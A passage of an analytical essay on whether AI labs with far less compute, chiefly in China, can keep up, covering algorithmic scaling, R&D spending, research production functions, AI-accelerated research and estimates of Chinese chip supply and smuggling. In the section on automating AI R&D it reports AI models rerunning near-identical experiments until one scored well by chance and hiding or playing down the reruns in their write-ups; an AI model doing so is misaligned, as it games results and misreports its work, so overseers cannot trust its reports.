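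Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the recipes' benefits, since much of the work on model design aimed at keeping very large runs stable. The gain from better data, by contrast, may shrink at scale. Removing poor text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb text of mixed quality and needs far more text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found data filtering helps at low compute and stops helping once compute is large enough. Careful curation may therefore help a smaller lab but not the leader.

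### Post-training

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, has driven much of the recent progress, and experiments on how it scales are newer and fewer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip, on the question. They described the share of problems a model solves after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

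R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A recipe can improve quickly at first but have a low ceiling. Take two invented recipes with R₀ = 0 and B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of that after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of that after 4,000. The first leads by 33% to 30% at 4,000 hours, they tie at 8,000, and the second leads by 53% to 47% at 32,000. A lab that could do only short runs and simply compared scores would choose the first recipe, even though the second does better in long runs.

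Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real methods, but they also found that it can be detected with less compute, by fitting the curve to the early part of a run to estimate the ceiling. For their own recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results out to 100,000. Most of their comparisons used runs of 16,000 GPU-hours or less, about a sixth of the compute of the largest run. Some of the improvements also needed almost no extra compute. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

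*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the evidence to agents, models that act in several steps. It tests a rule for dividing a training budget, fitted on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters at up to eight times a base amount of compute. When the rule was used to train a 14-billion-parameter model at 32 times the base amount, the model's success rate was about 51%, against 43% and 47% for two simpler rules. This gain is equivalent to using 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute. The rule worked at four times the compute of any run used to fit it, which suggests that small labs can find good post-training recipes without running them at full size first.

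Neither experiment shows whether reinforcement learning as a whole favours large labs. Forethought gives reasons to expect that it does. A model has to solve some problems by itself before there is any success to reward, and small models tend to level off at lower performance than large ones. No one has published a curve of efficiency gain against compute for reinforcement learning like the one for the Transformer. These experiments also measure success on tasks close to the training problems, but much of the technique's value depends on how well it carries over to new ones.

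### Inventing a method and profiting from it

Inventing a method can take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to get the most from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The Transformer's advantage was large at that size and kept growing in runs thousands of times bigger.

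Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute that each original paper reported. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware capacity than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no total compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, but some of these needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory across chips, took hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s. Barnett concludes that American controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

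The figures leave out failed experiments and, in most cases, later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large runs. They also exclude the closed labs, which work at the largest scales. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, total compute grew about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028, with hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A well-funded national champion could easily meet that requirement, but a small start-up could not.

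When inventing an algorithm takes little compute, a lab with few chips can contribute ideas, as DeepSeek did with five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for its V3 model. If the lab publishes its ideas, it gains no lasting advantage, because the leader can apply them to larger runs.

### A lab held at low compute

Patel and Han's 1.6-fold yearly gain is the closest available measure of how much public progress helps a developer that never gets more chips. At that rate, a tenfold saving in compute takes ln 10 / ln 1.6 ≈ 4.9 years, compared with 2.1 years if the historical threefold rate applied at every size. A lab whose compute stayed fixed would therefore need about five years to match what a lab with ten times the compute can do today, using the same public methods.

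A follower whose compute keeps pace with the leader's is much better off, because both can use the Transformer, Chinchilla's balance and mixture of experts at sizes where they work well. If compute grows fourfold a year for both and the scale-independent part of software progress is 1.6-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 15 months behind, compared with 11 months if software progress counts at its full threefold rate. Comparisons of released models also suggest that shared methods play a modest role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain to them while compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. It also finds that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same ability, so a lab with unusually good private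 methods could do much better than these averages.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a reason for more optimism about small runs. They describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more compute. But they point out that labs may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers who expected to stay short of compute would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. The experiments cannot rule this out, because nearly all the methods tested come from a period when the leading labs' compute was growing fast.

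## Does finding new methods itself take computing power?

Barnett's compute totals for well-known innovations cover only the experiments reported in the original papers. Company accounts suggest that the whole search for better methods, including failures, takes far more compute than the training runs that use those methods.

### What labs spend on the search

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what MiniMax, Zhipu AI and OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released. MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had earlier worked from reports about the company's 2024 expenses.

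To estimate the cost of a training run, Denain and Wu divided its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually delivers per hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent per chip. For example, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP on chips that are rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and sustain a quarter of that speed needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $9 million at $2 an hour. Their assumptions about speed and rent are uncertain enough that the same run could cost from $5 million to $22 million.

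| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

By these estimates, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and about 40 times as much on everything else, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. It spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu on final runs and about 24 times as much on everything else. The estimates cover different periods, and the gap has probably grown. Epoch AI reported a projection that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

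A follower that could copy the leader's methods would need few experiments and would spend most of its compute on final runs. Neither Chinese lab spent most of its compute that way. MiniMax's higher share for final runs slightly supports the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and without that model its share is about 12%. These shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

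Labs fund experiments because they expect them to be worth the money, but the amount they spend doesn't show how many discoveries they would lose with a tenth of the budget.

### A formula for research output

Economists study that question with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote the speed at which a lab improves its algorithms as

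dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is the researchers' labour and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, since two teams working in parallel may try the same thing. F combines the two inputs into a single measure of research effort:

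F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how important compute is relative to labour. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, a lab minimising its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about σ × 10%.

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and a lab keeps all its researchers but loses nine tenths of its compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, the lab's research effort falls to (0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5)² ≈ 0.43 of its former level. At an elasticity of 1, it falls to √0.1 ≈ 0.32. At 0.1, where researchers can hardly replace compute, it falls to 0.11.

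These fractions translate into a lag in months if the follower invents all its own methods, research effort grows at the same rate in both labs, and φ + λ = 1. The follower's algorithmic efficiency then settles at the same fraction of the leader's as its research effort. With a tenth of the compute and 0.32 of the efficiency, the follower has about a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute. At the earlier illustrative growth rate of 12 times a year, that is a lag of 17 months, compared with 11 months if the labs share all their methods. The lag would be 15 months at an elasticity of 2 and 22 months at 0.1. Real labs share some methods, so their lag falls between the figures for no sharing and full sharing.

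### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much compute per employee each lab used as wages rose and compute became cheaper. Labs shifted strongly toward compute, which gave an estimated σ of 2.58, meaning that researchers and compute replace each other easily.

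They then changed what counts as an input. As models get bigger, a useful experiment may have to get bigger too, so they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from small runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

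The reversal comes from how prices changed. A single FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, but a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than compute prices fell. Labs bought more compute throughout. If compute is priced per FLOP, they seem to have substituted it for labor as it got cheaper. But if it is priced per experiment, they bought more even as it got more expensive, which suggests that research depends on compute.

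The version based on raw compute uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and it did. The high elasticity is also fragile, falling to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means compute and researchers are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

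The version based on experiments has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, which probably helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

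Denain and Wu's figures are another reason for caution, because they put OpenAI's final training runs at about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024. Much of what the press report counted as training was therefore probably trial runs. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Better records could settle some of this, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute.

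For a lab short of chips, the implications of the two versions differ from what the elasticities alone suggest. In the version based on experiments, research compute matters relative to the size of the lab's own training runs. A lab with a tenth of the leader's research compute that also trains models a tenth of the size can run as many experiments near its own frontier as the leader can near its own. It would run fewer only if it tried to match the leader's scale, but by staying small it would miss methods that help mainly in large runs. A follower that is better at predicting large runs from small ones, with a higher x, would get more out of the same chips. Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves for reinforcement learning are one way to make such predictions.

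### Whether scarcity or money attracts better ideas

In the worked example, both labs have equally good researchers. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that this is realistic. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

Ho also considers the argument that followers can take more risks. A failed training run costs a small lab less, so it can gamble on unusual designs that could save a lot of compute, while the richest labs may stick to recipes they trust. DeepSeek has produced several such designs. But Ho points out that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and he thinks rich labs are more likely to innovate faster. The effects of compute and talent can't be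 separated in this record, because the same companies had the most of both.

### How much AI already speeds up research

If AI systems can do researchers' work, a lab can turn compute into research labour. The most detailed evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

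Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend in the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

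Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. At the illustrative rates, effective compute grows 12 times a year, 4 times from compute and 3 times from software. Twice that pace is 12 × 12 = 144 times a year. If compute still grows only 4 times, software has to improve 36 times a year, which is about 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3 for this speedup. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, research output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

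Thomas Kwa gave a lower figure in a July note from METR (2026), guessing that a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output would double overall R&D. Others at METR disagree with his model.

METR's finding is also evidence about the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, then without more compute, even unlimited labour could only double a lab's research output. If AI assistance alone made software progress 2.5 or 3 times as fast, labour must be able to replace compute more easily than those values imply.

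Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that AI alone explains the acceleration. When each researcher can test more ideas, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour rises 3.5-fold and compute stays fixed, progress is twice as fast. If both rise 3.5-fold, progress is 3.5 times as fast. Once Tadepalli allows for such a rise in compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. If that is right, AI researchers most benefit the labs that can buy the compute to run more experiments.

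AI is still weak at inventing new methods on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new post-training technique. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slower training it caused. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups hid or played down the reruns. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still didn't match the human method, so the models had trouble implementing a good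 idea as well as coming up with one.

Prime Intellect got a similar result when it set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun. None found a fundamentally new method, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than most of the other models, which included Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Stronger models chose better experiments and read noisy results more carefully. AI can speed up a lab a great deal without contributing new ideas, because much of the lab's work consists of known steps. For example, The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt.

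### Who gains when AI does the research

Whitfill and Wu add AI systems that do research to their formula by writing labour as L = H + A × K_inf / c. H is human labour, A is the quality of the algorithms, K_inf is the compute for running AI researchers, and c is the compute each one needs. Better algorithms and more chips both increase the number of AI researchers.

The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal human staff, again with equal weights, and shows the follower's research effort as a fraction of the leader's. In the last column, AI adds nine units of labour to the leader's one unit of human labour. The follower can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so AI adds 0.9 units to its labour.

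| Elasticity | No AI researchers | AI multiplies both labs' labour by 10 | AI labour in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The best case for the follower is an elasticity of 2 with equal access to AI labour. The abundant AI labour then partly makes up for scarce chips, and the follower reaches 70% of the leader's effort. Equal access would require the follower to devote a far larger share of its compute to AI researchers, or to need much less compute for each one.

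If AI labour depends on chips in the same way for the leader and the follower, the follower falls further behind at nearly every elasticity. Human researchers were the one input it had in full, and they matter less as AI does more of the work. Eventually both research inputs depend on compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a tenth of its research effort at any elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues list four inputs that could limit automated research: human labour, which the follower has, and compute for experiments, inference and training, which it is short of.

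The leading lab also has better models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats automated research as many interdependent tasks, so the tasks only people can do slow down all the others. More capable AI leaves fewer such tasks, and the lab with the best models gets past them first.

Duplicated research helps the lab that is behind. If λ is 0.5, a lab with a tenth of the leader's research effort improves its algorithms at √0.1, or about 32%, of the leader's speed, provided both start from the same level. A lab running a million AI researchers may have many of them testing the same idea. Cotra's time-warp comparison suggests that a lab could partly avoid this by running its AI researchers faster instead of running more of them. One researcher working ten times as fast doesn't repeat a colleague's work the way ten separate people might.

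Whitfill and Wu also describe when the leader could pull away. If chips are fixed and both the elasticity and φ + λ are above 1, each improvement in algorithms supplies enough extra AI labour to speed up the next. A lab that enters this loop a few months early could keep widening its lead. If the elasticity is below 1, experiments become the bottleneck and the loop fades, unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The leader would then stay ahead by an amount that depends mainly on its compute.

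Automated research seems more likely to widen the gap than to close it, and Ho expects this could happen even if the ratio of compute stays the same. Automated research would favour the follower only if the elasticity were high and access to strong AI researchers were cheap, and the evidence for a high elasticity is weak.

The change may not show up in the lag in months for some time. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind while both labs' effective compute grows 12 times a year, so the leader has 12 times as much. If the leader's pace doubles today and the follower's doesn't, the leader will have 144 times as much effective compute as the follower a year from now. But the follower will have just reached the level the leader is at today, so it will still be 12 months behind.

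## Chips: what each side makes, buys and owns

In the worked examples so far, the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute. That is about right for China and the United States, but the ratio depends on whether one counts only the chips that Chinese companies bought or made legally, or also includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Nobody publishes a full count, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, customs records, court cases and chips they have taken apart.

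### Counting the chips that exist

Most estimates of who owns AI chips start with what chip companies report to investors. Epoch AI infers how many chips Nvidia and other vendors have delivered from their revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It assigns a range to each uncertain input and runs a simulation that draws from those ranges many times to produce a middle estimate and an interval. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about 5 million H100e. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

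Epoch AI combined customs records with figures for domestic production to calculate its American share of 72% and its Chinese share of about 10%. Customs records can also point to trade missing from company accounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia.

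ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's supply channel by channel.

| Source of China's compute | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
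| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made chips. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and several smaller designers supply the rest. A colleague separately estimated the compute Chinese labs need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. A reader cited a Chinese government figure of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second for the end of 2025, which equals about 0.8 million H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside the country.

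If the world has about 20 million H100e, as ChinaTalk assumes, the five American companies own about 14 million. That is 14 times what Chinese companies own by Epoch AI's count, and about 8 times the 1.8 million figure. If the chips that Chinese companies rent all belong to these five, counting them for China instead lowers the ratio to about 5. Renting is generally legal, and the rented chips include some of Nvidia's newest. ChinaTalk doubts that they can be used for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. A reader objected that China's own limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. That seems right, because most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building.

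### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts from allegations by prosecutors and journalists that nearly 300,000 H100e left legitimate channels. Epoch AI discounts this figure because courts have not tested most of the allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells in a year and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass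 dealers, which gives 700,000. The final figure combines the two but gives more weight to the first, because indictments give specific quantities.

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the allegedly diverted chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news, so another large case could easily change these totals again. But even the top of Epoch AI's range is small compared with American supply. Broadcom, which builds Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

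### What Huawei and Nvidia make in a year

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold, so a country's share of current production soon becomes its share of the total. If total compute settles into the same growth rate and software improves threefold a year, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lag of 14 months instead of 11.

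Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% using the ends of the estimates most favorable to Huawei. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with on average about a seventh of the rated speed of Nvidia's.

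Huawei doesn't publish production figures. Epoch AI instead estimates how much memory the company can get, because memory limits how many chips it can finish.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories make in volume |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, plus memory smuggled in 2025 |
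| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Memory smuggled in 2026 |

Analysts who took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei finished in late 2024 and 2025 would have contained about 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth were lost in assembly, Huawei would have used 7.6 million and had 2.8 million left. That would be enough for 350,000 more chips at eight stacks each, or 280,000 after the same losses. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000 chips.

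Each of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as about three quarters, for a total of roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar result for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 by multiplying the chip speeds in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans by assumed production volumes. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the chips' total computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. Both studies rely on the companies' published plans, which partly explains why they agree.

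Huawei's share is probably already falling. Its output grows about 1.6-fold in 2026, from roughly 550,000 H100e in 2025, while the world's grows about 2.5-fold. Nvidia is also only one of the American suppliers. The American lead depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

### Why each Chinese chip is weaker

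A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on it. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million on each square millimetre with its best process in mass production. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC can print finer patterns on older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and causes more failures. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage in density through 2030.

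A designer can make up for low transistor density by using more silicon, but a larger die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work shrinks exponentially as their area grows. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of a phone processor's 137-square-millimetre dies work. At the same defect rate, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

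The same formula probably explains why Huawei's newer chip, the 950, has smaller dies and is slower on paper than the older 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 and relies much more on SMIC. In the phone example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as many working dies from the same number started. It can also fit more of the smaller dies on each wafer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman (2025), cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

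Nvidia's B300, the main point of comparison in 2026, performs 13.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, while the Ascend 950 performs 2 × 10^15. The nearly sevenfold gap comes from differences in silicon area, chip design and power supply, as well as density.

### Why Huawei makes too few

An AI chip also needs memory to hold the model it is running. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. The stacks are difficult to make, and no Chinese company has much experience making them.

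In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis explained why memory had become the limit on Huawei's production of Ascend chips. SMIC had capacity for about 45,000 wafers a month at its advanced processes by the end of 2025, and would need at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend dies. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle, but at most 300,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography machines.

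Patel and colleagues' figure for chips using Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's current figure of 240,000. Their forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 looks too low, mainly because Huawei found a way to use ordinary memory in half of its chips. They had considered that option but called slower memory unsuitable for leading models.

Huawei split the work of answering a question between two chips, the 950PR and the 950DT. A model first reads the whole prompt, a step called *prefill* that takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a step called *decode*, and for each token it has to read its parameters and stored data about the conversation from memory again. The 950PR handles prefill with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT handles decode at 4 terabytes per second. Epoch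 AI infers that the 950PR's memory is not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because a photograph shows it too far from the processor. There is some doubt about this, because the chip's own software labels the memory as HBM in a test by SemiAnalysis.

Chinese HBM is improving slowly. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) described plans to start full production with as little as 20% of the chips usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. If 25% were usable, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each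 usable one.

*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November, although Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM and had not named the supplier. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia sorts only the processors.

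### The path to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The projection assumes that CXMT raises the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the output.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
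|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute produced | about 200× | about 100× |

As China makes more memory, the weakness of its processors matters more. Nvidia is moving to much faster chips, while Huawei is staying on similar manufacturing processes.

The 1% figure leaves out smuggled memory and the slower memory in the 950PR. If Huawei kept making 750,000 950PRs a year, those chips would add about 380,000 H100e and raise Huawei's share to about 1.4%. Its share would reach about 11% if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, which would cost more than $40 billion. The projection for Nvidia is also uncertain, because the company is considering much less memory for its 2028 chip. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap is more than 20-fold.

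Under a deliberately optimistic calculation, China would make 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which is only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so the rest of the fourfold gain, a factor of roughly 3.3, would have to come from larger dies, more dies in each package and better design. The 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Meanwhile, the gap between the two companies' best chips should widen from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

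After that, Huawei is counting on *LogicFolding*, its name for stacking layers of processing circuits. Stacking fits more transistors on each square millimetre without finer printing, and it shortens some of the chip's wires. Huawei is starting with phone chips, where it reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power use. It plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030 and to match the density of a far more advanced 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

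Phone chips are easier to start stacking with because they are small and run cool. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone-sized dies work, so about half of two-layer stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7). With 800-square-millimetre dies, only about 1% would. China has an advantage in packaging because its firms have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades and most of the machines for bonding layers together are free of export controls. The controls do cover some tools for stacking three or more layers. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own chips in 2028, on a denser process.

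### Systems designed around weaker chips

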